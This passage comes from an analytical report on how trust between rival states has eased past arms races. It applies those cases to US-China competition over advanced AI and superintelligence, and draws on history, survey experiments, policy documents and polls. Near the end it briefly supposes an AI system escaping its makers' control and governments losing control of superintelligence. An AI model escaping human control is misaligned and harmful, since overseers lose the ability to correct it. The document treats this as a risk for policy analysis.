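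Leaders can build trust faster than societies can, since two presidents can meet several times in a year and may come to believe each other. This is one reason to take Wheeler's emphasis on face-to-face contact seriously. But H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4* notes that only one of the three cases in his book *Trusting Enemies* ended in a real bond of trust and an agreement. Personal trust is also lost when the leader leaves office, and in AI it would have to restrain companies whose executives did not attend the meetings.

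A crisis might build trust faster. Wille, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts*, argue that trust can grow out of conflict, because the parties learn about their own and each other's interests and identities when they make high-stakes decisions. Two governments could learn more from an AI accident that both handled honestly than from years of polite meetings, but the accident could also convince each of them that the other had caused it.

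Minimalist trust therefore seems possible on the timescale of AI development, but maximalist trust seems to require slower development. An agreement to slow it would give the two countries more time to learn, but they would have to reach that agreement with the little trust they have now.

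## What past rivalries show about trust

If trust changes what rivals want, it should appear before their interests change, or at least before they do things that interest alone can't explain. In three well-known cases of rivals who stopped arming against each other, something else came before trust, though trust seems to have affected how far the rivals went.

### Gorbachev and Reagan

Late 1983 was one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a missile defence programme, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of missile talks in Geneva. Reagan softened his tone in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, with a speech about the hopes ordinary Russians and Americans shared. In his memoirs he recalled sensing that he could break down the mistrust if he got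 a Soviet leader alone in a room.

When Gorbachev took over in March 1985, he inherited a stagnant economy, a war in Afghanistan and an enormous military budget. That summer he suspended nuclear tests, and in November he met Reagan in Geneva. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but could not agree on missile defence. Gorbachev then dropped his demand that a deal on medium-range missiles wait for limits on missile defence. In December 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, which abolished an entire class of nuclear weapons, as Wheeler, Baker and Considine recall in *Trust or verification?* Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men, and asked for nothing in return.

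Economic need and a new leader therefore came before trust. But the economy had also been weak under Gorbachev's predecessors, who kept arming, and a government saves little money by destroying missiles it has already paid for. Gorbachev seems to have decided, partly under the influence of Soviet scientists, that the Soviet Union would be safer if the West feared it less. He suspended the tests before he met Reagan, so a personal bond can't have caused that change. The bond explains more about Reagan, who came to believe Gorbachev while some US officials suspected a trick.

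### Whether a bond between leaders can last

Wheeler's book *Trusting Enemies* (2018) focuses on such bonds. In his account, a leader must first suspect that the enemy is acting from fear. Meeting face to face then gives each leader clues about the other's character that are hard to fake. They begin to see their interests as compatible and each other as human beings, which Gorbachev called "the human factor", according to van de Wetering's review of the book. In the strongest cases, they stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Wheeler thinks they can read each other's peaceful gestures correctly only at this point, because a suspicious leader can explain away even a gesture that requires a major sacrifice.

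The political scientist Janice Gross Stein disagrees in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book. She cites the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, who flew to Jerusalem in 1977 and recognised Israel in front of its parliament. Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, intensely disliked each other. Yet Stein says that most of Israel's senior leaders understood what Sadat wanted, and after two years of hard bargaining the countries made a peace that still holds. Wheeler replies that the visit did not convince Begin and that the treaty required American mediation. Even if he is right about Begin, the treaty shows that enemies can make a lasting peace without a bond between their leaders.

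A warm relationship may also achieve very little. After meeting Kim Jong-un in Singapore in 2018, Donald Trump spoke of a "very special bond" and cancelled military exercises with South Korea that he called provocative. Their second summit, in Hanoi in 2019, failed. North Korea was soon testing short-range missiles, and it has kept its nuclear weapons. Wheeler thought it was too early to judge whether the bond was real or what he and Marcus Holmes call "fake bonding", in which a leader pretends to be friendly to win concessions.

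Wheeler thinks the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other. They formed no bond in their first two formal meetings, but they did at a private lunch in New York in September 1998, and the next February they launched a peace process in Lahore. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, had no part in the friendship. He wrecked the peace process by sending troops across the line of control at Kargil, and later that year he overthrew Sharif. Wheeler therefore says that a leader must be able to trust the other's capacity to keep a promise as well as his sincerity.

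Even leaders who control their armies eventually leave office. Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, did not automatically share his trust in Gorbachev. Bush left their Malta summit in December 1989 with a good opinion of Gorbachev, but within months he was wondering whether to believe Gorbachev's assurance that there would be no violence in the Baltic republics. The treaty outlasted the friendship, surviving until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Keren Yarhi-Milo, the other reviewer in the roundtable, objects that Wheeler does not show how trust spreads from two leaders to their countries. Wheeler accepts that this problem remains unsolved.

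### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil did more than most rivals to make their trust outlast the people who began it. In the 1970s both had military governments and ambitious nuclear programmes, and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's armed forces later ran a secret nuclear programme and dug a test shaft in the Amazon. Historians still disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb.

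Relations between Brazil and Argentina began to improve when they settled a dispute over a river. Brazil was building the huge Itaipu dam upstream of Argentina, and some Argentines feared it could be used to flood Buenos Aires. In 1979 the two countries and Paraguay agreed on how to share the water. The next year Brazil's military president, João Figueiredo, went to Buenos Aires and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Brazil gave Argentina diplomatic support during the Falklands War in 1982. Before Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, it told Brazil.

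All this happened before either country had a civilian president. Raúl Alfonsín took office in Argentina in December 1983 and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985. They met that November in the border town of Foz do Iguaçu and set up a joint group on nuclear policy. In 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney around Argentina's once-secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney gave him a similar tour in Brazil the following year. In 1991 their successors created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites.

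Argentina and Brazil also started from shared interests. Both governments resented foreign suppliers who withheld nuclear technology, and both were deep in debt and wanted more trade. Their civilian presidents, Alfonsín and Sarney, also wanted to reduce the power of their armed forces. But the two presidents opened their most sensitive plants to each other four years before any agreement on inspections, when each still had reason to worry about what the other's officers were doing. If they had acted on interest alone, they would more likely have demanded inspections first.

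The arrangement has since survived currency crises, an Argentine default and presidents of very different politics. Brazil still enriches uranium and is building a nuclear-powered submarine, but Argentina has not started a weapons programme in response. No outside power stationed troops in either country to keep the peace between them, so this case is harder for a realist to explain than Western Europe. But the risk was smaller than in the Cold War, because neither country had a bomb and each would probably have had years to react if the other had cheated.

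### France and Germany

After the Second World War, France first tried to keep Germany weak. It wanted to detach the Ruhr and the Saar, two centres of coal and steel, and in 1947 it signed an alliance with Britain against a future German attack. But the United States wanted a strong West Germany on its side in the Cold War, and France could not stop it.

In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and West German coal and steel under a common authority, so that neither country could build up a war industry on its own. The plan also suited French steelmakers, who needed coal from the Ruhr. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the authority in 1951.

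France still had little trust in Germany. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty to create a common European army, which would have rearmed West Germany. West Germany joined NATO the next year instead, after it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and Britain promised to keep troops on the Continent. The Saar returned to Germany in 1957. Charles de Gaulle and Konrad Adenauer, whose friendship became famous, first met in 1958. In 1963 they signed a treaty that committed their governments to regular meetings and set up youth exchanges, which millions have since joined.

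Defeat, American protection and economic need therefore came well before trust. The best evidence that trust eventually mattered comes from 1990, when German reunification left France with a much larger neighbour just as the Soviet threat was fading. The French president, François Mitterrand, was worried, but he responded by pressing for a common currency that would tie Germany more closely to its neighbours. French leaders in the 1920s and 1930s had instead looked for allies and built fortifications. American troops remained in Germany, so Mitterrand was not relying on German goodwill alone.

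### Chamberlain, Hitler and the end of détente

British policy in the 1930s shows what can go wrong when the other side is greedy. In 1935 Germany announced that it was building an air force and bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Britain responded with a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of its own. German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936 and Austria in 1938. That September Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times to meet Adolf Hitler, and at Munich he agreed that Germany could take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia.

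Chamberlain met Hitler in person and took German grievances seriously. After their first meeting, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Six months after the Munich Agreement, German troops occupied Prague. Hitler's earlier demands could pass for an attempt to correct the Treaty of Versailles or unite Germans in one state, but the occupation of Prague could not. Britain then promised to defend Poland.

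Britain survived partly because Chamberlain had not relied on trust alone. While he negotiated, his government built fighters and a chain of radar stations, which were vital when Germany attacked from the air in 1940. They were of little use for invading Germany, so they would have done little harm if Hitler had merely been frightened.

The collapse of *détente*, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the 1970s, is a different kind of failure, because both sides benefited from cooperating. In Moscow in 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences. They also promised not to seek advantage at each other's expense, but they understood this promise differently. Soviet leaders thought they could still support revolutions abroad, and they backed one side in Angola's civil war in 1975. The United States worked to push Soviet influence out of the Middle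 East. Congress tied trade with the Soviet Union to the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate, which Moscow resented as interference.

In 1976 Gerald Ford, who had become president when Nixon resigned, stopped using the word "détente". The Soviet Union began to deploy new missiles aimed at Western Europe. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed a second arms treaty in June 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying the treaty.

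*'A presumption of trust' in international society* (2020) recounts the theorist Nicholas Rengger's argument that cooperation based only on calculations of interest is prone to break down. Détente partly fits his argument, since the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other's moves in Africa and the Middle East as proof of bad faith. But both largely kept to the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty until 1986, which suggests that a shared interest can preserve an arms limit for some time after trust has gone.

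### Experiments on reassurance

Historical cases are few, and the outcome of each has several possible causes. Experiments can change one thing at a time, although they study people rather than governments. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, surveyed 813 staff of American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 members of the public. Everyone read about an unnamed, fast-growing country that was not a democracy. Some were randomly assigned to read that it followed international norms when it gave aid, and others that it broke them. Its leaders also said either that they were satisfied with their influence in institutions such as the World Bank or that they wanted more.

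| Share who saw the country as a threat to US national security | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It followed aid norms | 29.5% | 26.1% |
| It broke aid norms | 56.2% | 43.0% |

Statements by the country's leaders made less difference. When the leaders expressed satisfaction instead of dissatisfaction, the share of experts who felt threatened fell from 46% to 39%. The drop was about 15 points when the country followed the norms, but there was no detectable effect when it broke them. Good behaviour also raised the experts' support for giving the country more influence in international institutions by 24 points, while the leaders' statements had no effect on it.

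The results are less encouraging when the rising power is China. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. Participants read that China's foreign minister had defended the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme. Some read only that, while others also read one of three arguments. All of them then rated how threatening the programme was, from 0 to 6.

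When the minister said that China was forgiving African debts, which costs it money, think tank researchers rated the threat half a point lower. A promise of gains for everyone, including the United States, had a similar effect on security experts and East Asia experts, who otherwise disagreed about China. But when he appealed to fairness by complaining of American double standards, policymakers and the public felt about 0.23 points more threatened.

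None of the three arguments reassured the policymakers, who had also started out more worried than anyone else. The survey included only 255 policymakers, or roughly 64 per version if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested a single news item, whereas Gorbachev made concessions for years before most American officials believed him.

Asking people to think harder about the security dilemma doesn't seem to help much. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel surveys in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023. They prompted people to consider trade ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between attack and defence, or how each side's fears feed the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

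Kertzer, Brutger and Quek went further in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024) and asked people in both countries to take the other side's point of view. This often made them favour escalation. Someone who already thinks a rival is hostile may imagine that hostility more vividly. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that perspective-taking carries risks. These findings count against the hope that security dilemma sensibility will lead to restraint, although a survey prompt is a weak substitute for Gorbachev's years of thinking about Western fears.

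### From survey subjects to governments

A common objection to these experiments is that leaders don't think like ordinary people. In 2022, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate how much the two groups differ. In another study, of members of the Israeli parliament, costly signals affected how both leaders and the public judged a country's resolve. Whether they could be persuaded that an enemy was peaceful is a separate question.

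The bigger difference is that governments decide in groups. In a large experiment published in 2025, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and revised that judgment less when given new information. If groups judge peaceful intentions in the same way, a president's advisers may be harder to reassure together than individually.

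Officials also have careers to protect. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. Their views on China varied considerably, but many complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter reported professional pressure. An official who privately finds a Chinese offer convincing may therefore keep quiet, in which case an anonymous survey would overestimate how much the offer changed policy.

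Surveys are most useful for showing which kinds of reassurance are worth trying. They suggest that actions work better than words, that words help when they match the actions, and that a demand for equal treatment can sound like a threat. They can't show how a government would respond to several years of consistent behaviour, and they leave out Chinese officials, whose judgment matters as much as Americans'. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports that 17% of the Chinese public saw the United States as a friend in 2025, but a majority still wanted to combine cooperation with containment.

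### What Washington and Beijing have and lack

In all three successful cases, at least one government had come to think that the rivalry was doing it more harm than good. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think that now. Fear of losing control of superintelligence could have a similar effect, but only if it became as hard for leaders to ignore as Soviet stagnation or Latin American debt.

The rivals had also settled or contained their most dangerous territorial disputes. Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over the river before they opened their nuclear plants to each other. In 1975, ten years before Gorbachev took power, the United States and the Soviet Union joined other countries in accepting Europe's borders at Helsinki. The United States and China have no such settlement over Taiwan. *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, an essay from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network,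 casts doubt on whether either government's intentions are really defensive. If that is right, either government could repeat Chamberlain's mistake by trusting the other.

China and the United States do meet one condition, protection against betrayal. Gorbachev could give up missiles because he had thousands of other nuclear weapons, and France had American troops next door. China and the United States both have nuclear deterrents, so for now neither has to stake its survival on the other's promises about AI.

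Gorbachev made his largest cuts where the Soviet Union was ahead, in medium-range missiles and troops. The closest equivalent in AI would be an American concession on computing power, where the United States is ahead. It could make that concession more safely than China could, but many Americans see the lead as their main protection.

The successful cases also took time. Argentina and Brazil took 12 years to get from the river agreement to joint inspections, and France and West Germany signed their treaty of friendship 13 years after Schuman's proposal. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty less than three years after Gorbachev's appointment, but they were bargaining over missiles that both sides understood and could count.

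## When trust in technology reassures a state but not its rivals

Governments know far less about what advanced AI will do than the superpowers knew about their missiles, yet they write about AI with great confidence. That confidence may reassure the government itself, but it does little to reassure rivals and may even frighten them.

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, suggest that generalised trust in science and technology may give a state ontological security, the stable sense of identity that Mitzen thinks states want. Particularised distrust of other states can meanwhile make it physically less safe. (Rathbun's generalised trust is a disposition to trust people. Schmid and colleagues extend the term to scientific institutions and their products.)

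### Confidence in 31 policy documents

The researchers started from a list of national AI policies kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They collected what government offices and ministries in China, the European Union and the United States had published between 2015 and 2023, then kept the 11 Chinese, 9 European and 11 American documents that other scholars and think tanks treated as most influential. Six of these are about military uses of AI, and the rest cover AI more broadly. Two researchers split the documents equally and marked passages about how people and AI should work together and what future AI would bring.

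All three governments present AI as a tool that will improve people's lives. In a 2018 report that the study counts among the Chinese documents, researchers at Tsinghua University imagine AI as a "super assistant" that takes over repetitive and dangerous work. In 2020 the White House's science office argued that avoiding AI because of its possible harms could be as bad as the harms themselves, since people and the nation would lose the benefits. It therefore wanted the public to trust AI more.

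The three governments also think they can manage the risks, though they worry about different ones. The EU writes most about risk, including manipulation and threats to privacy, and wants people to oversee high-risk systems. The Chinese documents concentrate on technical flaws that make AI fragile or unpredictable, while the American ones rely on testing and on AI that can explain its decisions to its operators. The EU's expert group admits that a model's answers can't always be explained, but it proposes audits and clear records to compensate. Schmid and colleagues trace this confidence to human–computer interaction, the field that studies how to design computers around the people who use them. Its researchers tend to assume that good design can keep people in charge.

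China, the United States and the European Union all see AI as a source of military and geopolitical power. China's 2017 plan called for a "first-mover advantage" and for civilian and military researchers to share resources. An American commission wrote that AI would bring enormous power to the countries that harnessed it. The European Defence Agency linked AI to Europe's strategic autonomy.

Bilgic argues that trust can change identities, but Schmid and colleagues found "no substantial change" in how the three governments saw one another. They still treated each other as competitors and possible threats. This is unsurprising, because the documents discuss trust in AI, which doesn't require one government to make itself vulnerable to another.

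An AI strategy can still make a government feel more secure in its identity. Officials identify risks, write rules and promise prosperity, as they have done with earlier technologies, so they can go on seeing themselves as their citizens' protectors. Each government also presents itself in its own way, the EU as the defender of rights and the United States as the leading inventor. The United States is comfortable enough in that role to describe AI as a teammate as well as a tool. These self-images depend partly on contrast with other governments.

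### What the documents cannot show

The study has some weaknesses. The researchers looked for influential documents that were available in English, and they read several of the Chinese ones in translations by American think tanks. This matters in a study of emotional tone because a translator can make a sentence warmer or colder. Only one person coded each document, so the researchers could not measure how often two readers would agree.

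Some of the most quotable passages came from outside government. A university institute wrote the Tsinghua report, and the commission that wrote about enormous power was an independent body created by Congress. The documents are also fairly old. Only one, a January 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, appeared after the release of ChatGPT.

More fundamentally, policy documents are a poor guide to what governments privately believe. Government strategies on any subject usually promise benefits and present the risks as under control, because a ministry that called a technology unmanageable would struggle to get money for it. The officials who wrote these documents may have been much less confident than they sounded.

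The documents also can't show that confidence in AI caused anything. Testing that would require knowing whether governments raced harder after becoming more confident, and whether fear of their rivals would have led them to do so anyway. Schmid and colleagues are rightly cautious, concluding only that the search for ontological security may make the world physically less secure.

### The strategies of 2025 and 2026

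More recent American strategies fit most of the pattern. In The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Donald Trump promises scientific discoveries and new industries, then calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth sent the armed forces a new AI strategy for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The memo (Department of War, 2026) opens with Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". As in the older documents, the same technology is supposed to improve lives and win wars.

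Hegseth said the United States needed this dominance so that no adversary could use AI to put American citizens at risk, according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*. A Chinese planner could believe he was sincere and still worry, because an American lead large enough to remove every such risk would leave China exposed.

The attitude to risk has changed. The older documents generally presented testing and human control as the way to make AI trustworthy enough to use. Hegseth worries more about delay. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* recounts that he wrote "Speed wins" and told commanders to treat how fast they adopt AI as one of the decisive variables. He may be so confident in the technology that he sees little need to dwell on its risks, which would fit Schmid and colleagues' theory. Or he may think the risks are serious but that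 losing to China would be worse, in which case he is hurrying out of fear.

Chinese statements have become more mixed. The warnings that the state security minister and *Qiushi* gave in the autumn of 2026 differ greatly from the 2018 description of AI as a super assistant. The EU still mostly fits the pattern. The AI Act it approved in 2024 treats the risks of civilian AI as manageable through rules, and exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

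### How confidence can speed up a race

Suppose two governments each see a 30% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and value the outcomes as in the earlier table, with losing the race as bad as winning is good. Each will then hold back if it is more than 26% confident that the other will hold back too.

Researchers then find better ways to control AI, and both governments lower their estimate of the risk to 15%. Each now needs to be 63% confident that the other will hold back before it will do the same, although neither has learned anything new about the other. If their estimate fell below 10%, neither would hold back even if it were certain that the other would.

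This can happen even if the governments are right about the risk. If each was 50% confident in the other, a pact that would have held at a 30% risk of disaster would collapse at 15%. People the pact had protected from superintelligence would then face at least a 15% chance of disaster because of a real improvement in safety. Safety research can therefore make an agreement harder to keep, but this is not a good reason to stop the research, since a race might start anyway.

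Once the risks of AI look manageable, officials start to worry more about the harm of waiting, since each month of delay leaves patients without better treatment and soldiers with older equipment. They begin to measure success by how quickly they adopt AI, as Hegseth told his commanders to do, and a colleague who wants another round of tests has to justify the delay.

The same belief makes a rival's progress look more dangerous. An American general who expects AI to help his forces find targets faster has to assume that it will do the same for China's. He may trust American engineers to keep their systems under control, but he can't supervise Chinese engineers. Whether he fears the weapons that skilled Chinese engineers could build or the accidents that careless ones could cause, he asks for more money. A Chinese general who reasons the same way then has a larger American programme to worry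 about.

Beijing's reaction to Mythos is some evidence for this last step. But nobody has traced the whole sequence in a real government, and it could fail at several points. A government confident that AI can find and fix flaws in its own networks may feel safer and see less need to compete. One that thinks of AI as a useful product, like electricity, may see no reason to rush towards superintelligence. Confidence speeds up a race mainly when a government thinks AI is powerful enough to threaten it and controllable enough to build.

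### Trusted insiders and distrusted outsiders

Trust within a group can add to the problem. Bilgic and colleagues criticise the assumption that more trust always means more security, using the Norwegian state's language about immigrants as their example. If a state tells its citizens that they are safe because they trust one another, an immigrant who has harmed nobody can still seem to threaten their safety by weakening that trust. The state strengthens a "trusting we" partly by describing outsiders whom the group should not trust.

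Norway is only an example, and a study of what a state says about immigrants cannot show how much its citizens came to distrust them. But the argument applies easily to AI, because governments often sort foreign companies into trusted and untrusted suppliers. According to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the American plan heavily emphasizes national security, with aims ranging from securing AI supply chains to countering adversaries in international bodies.

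States have good reasons to be careful about foreign suppliers, which might hide a way into their software or stop deliveries during a crisis. But it matters how a supplier can earn trust. If the United States trusted any company that let independent engineers inspect its products and promptly reported security flaws, a Chinese company could try to qualify. No Chinese company could qualify, whatever it did, if the United States trusted only companies from allied countries.

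An American official could reply that nationality matters because even an honest company may have to obey its government. Beijing might order a company to change its software after an engineer has inspected it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping foreign software out of a power grid or a missile system. It is less convincing for a translation app, and a broad ban would raise the same suspicions in Beijing as the chip rule.

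An alliance of democracies like the one Amodei proposed would include or exclude whole countries. It might stop its members from racing each other, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, fewer competitors make a race safer. But Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) notes that the race has already narrowed to the United States and China, so the alliance would probably do more to increase hostility than to reduce the number of serious competitors.

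The members might still want the alliance for other reasons, such as protection against Chinese pressure. They could limit the damage by offering China some arrangements that don't depend on its form of government, such as reporting dangerous accidents.

### Whom the public trusts with AI

The best cross-country figures on trust in governments to regulate AI come from surveys in early 2025 in 25 countries, which did not include China. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives the medians across those countries.

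| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

According to Axios, 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI, slightly more than trusted the EU. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of people in Japan trusted China to do so. But in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it.

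People who were more excited than concerned about AI tended to trust foreign regulators more, which complicates the idea that trust in technology does nothing for trust in other countries. In Brazil, 58% of the excited group trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 30% of the concerned group. In Mexico, the figures for trust in China were 56% and 32%. Enthusiasm for AI may make people more relaxed about who controls it, or some people may be more trusting in general. But neither Brazil nor Mexico is racing China or the United States, and it is easier to trust a country to write sensible rules than to trust it not to use AI as a weapon.

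A more recent poll separates people's confidence in a country's technology from their trust in it. In June 2026 the consultancy Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, people thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. South China Morning Post (2026) puts the share at 40% or more in Canada, Britain and France. (Some coverage called this a clear majority, which 40% is not.)

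But when pollsters asked whose models people trusted, respondents preferred those from their own country, then Japanese ones, with American ones just behind, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Trust also had a limited effect on what people used. Most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway, which is reliance without trust in the terms used earlier.

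Pew Research Center found in 2026 that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI than the United States as to say the reverse, though many weren't sure. About 43% thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it was not too important or not at all important. An American politician who wants to develop AI faster can appeal to people who think their country should be ahead and believe it is behind.

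The 2025 figures on trust in regulators may already be out of date. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports a survey of general attitudes conducted from February to May 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel had launched against Iran. People viewed the United States more positively than China in only six of the 36 countries and territories surveyed (WRVO, 2026). In 2025, people who liked a country were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI, so America's ten-point advantage over China in trust may have shrunk. Stanford's 2026 AI Index still used the 2025 figures for this question (Stanford HAI, *Public Opinion*).

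### Whether shared fear would work better

Two governments that are confident in AI can agree completely about the technology and still race, because each wants the benefits first. If both fear losing control of it, each has a selfish reason to hold back and needs less trust in the other to do so.

However, what they are afraid of matters a great deal. An American official who fears Chinese AI will usually want to build American AI faster. For fear to restrain him, he has to think superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, including his own country. If he put the chance of losing control at 30% for a Chinese project but only 5% for an American one, he would want to build it regardless of what he expected China to do, and he could sincerely say he was doing it for safety.

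Fear of AI may also reduce trust. In the 2025 surveys, people who were mainly concerned about AI generally had less trust in China and the United States to regulate it. A frightened public might therefore support a pause in principle but doubt that the other country would comply. Fear also varies between countries. Public First found that Americans' feelings about AI had fallen from strongly positive to barely positive in two years, while people in Asia and in emerging economies remained much more optimistic.

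Governments also have reason to doubt that their rivals are as afraid as they claim, since a state that is ahead could exaggerate the danger to slow the other down. China's foreign ministry already suspects this. Fear can also fade. If several years passed without a serious accident, or if a government came to believe it had solved the problem of control, that government would start to see the pact as a burden. Its rival might not notice the change until it had started building, and by then, as Tan's model suggests, fear of a catastrophe might do little to stop either of them.

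Even so, shared fear of losing control looks like a better basis for restraint than shared confidence. Getting both governments to believe in the same danger is hard, though. An American experiment showing that an AI system had escaped its makers' control would probably not convince Beijing on its own. If a Chinese laboratory replicated the result, Beijing would find the danger harder to dismiss, and Washington would have a better reason to believe that Chinese leaders were worried too.

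## When trust among scientists eases an arms race

The hope that scientists could convince rival governments of a shared danger is as old as nuclear weapons. In June 1950 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr published an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", in which countries would give one another free access to information about their science, industry and military preparations. He had been proposing this to Allied leaders since 1944, when he was helping to build the atomic bomb.

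### Bohr's open world

*Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes a memorandum that Bohr wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944. Bohr expected bombs to become more powerful and easier to make, and countries to compete in secret to build them. He thought the American lead would not last, and that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" to everyone. Preventing this competition would mean opening every major technical enterprise to international control. Bohr thought such control would work because making the explosive material required such unusual plants, but he doubted that governments would accept it unless they all gained security in return.

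Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union before finishing an atomic bomb, because a later offer would look like coercion. He thought scientists who had known one another before the war could make the first informal contact.

If governments had been able to inspect each other's factories, they would no longer have had to guess what those factories made, but they would still have had to guess about future leaders.

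Bohr hoped that his friendships with other scientists would build trust between governments, but they led his own side to distrust him. Winston Churchill met him in May 1944 and barely let him explain himself. Roosevelt was friendlier that August, but in September the two leaders decided to keep the bomb secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. According to Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, they were suspicious mainly because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited Bohr to Moscow. Bohr had written his polite refusal with the help of British intelligence, but Churchill still thought he "ought to be confined".

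Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Churchill and Roosevelt had also misunderstood the proposal. They thought Bohr wanted to tell the world about the bomb, but he wanted someone to talk privately to Stalin first. Bohr tried again in 1948 with US Secretary of State George Marshall, who did not take up the idea. By the time of the open letter, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the United States had decided to try to build a far more powerful one.

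Like Churchill, Soviet officials rejected openness. A Soviet physics journal first printed the letter in Russian in 1985. In an accompanying commentary, *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, Suvorov (1985) called an open world unrealisable and blamed capitalism.

Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour to suggest that an early approach would have worked. But secrecy also protected less than Churchill supposed. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Russians had known about the bomb project since 1942. The deeper problem was that Bohr's plan needed some of the trust it was supposed to create. Bohr replied in 1948 that even a rejected offer would help, because a government that refused would be admitting it had something to hide, but Stalin could easily have lived with that embarrassment.

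### Pugwash and missile defences

Later scientists succeeded by asking for much less. In 1957 Soviet and Western scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, when they had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. The Pugwash Conferences became regular, and from 1961 a smaller Soviet-American group met as well.

In the 1960s the American participants tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous. They argued that defences would speed up the arms race, because the cheapest way to counter them is to build more missiles. They also feared, as critics of the Bush administration's missile defences did later, that a country with defences would be more tempted to strike first in a crisis.

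Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, was not convinced at first. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, he argued that the Soviet Union should have defences (British Pugwash, 2025). He became more sympathetic after further informal meetings that year. Physics Today credits him and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, with helping to persuade their government.

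It took several years. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when the American defence secretary made it. But in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one.

Soviet scientists listened to the Americans' argument because they were friends, but they did not have to take it on trust. They could work out for themselves how many extra warheads would swamp a given number of interceptors.

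### What historians dispute

In slides published by Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel gives the strong version of the story, in which American scientists convinced Soviet scientists, who convinced their leaders. Evangelista's history *Unarmed Forces* makes the fullest case for it and disputes the view that such activists had negligible influence on the Cold War. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) discusses an assessment that Millionshchikov drafted for the Soviet Academy of Sciences in September 1972. The assessment traces six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, to Pugwash proposals, though Millionshchikov was reporting to his superiors on his own work.

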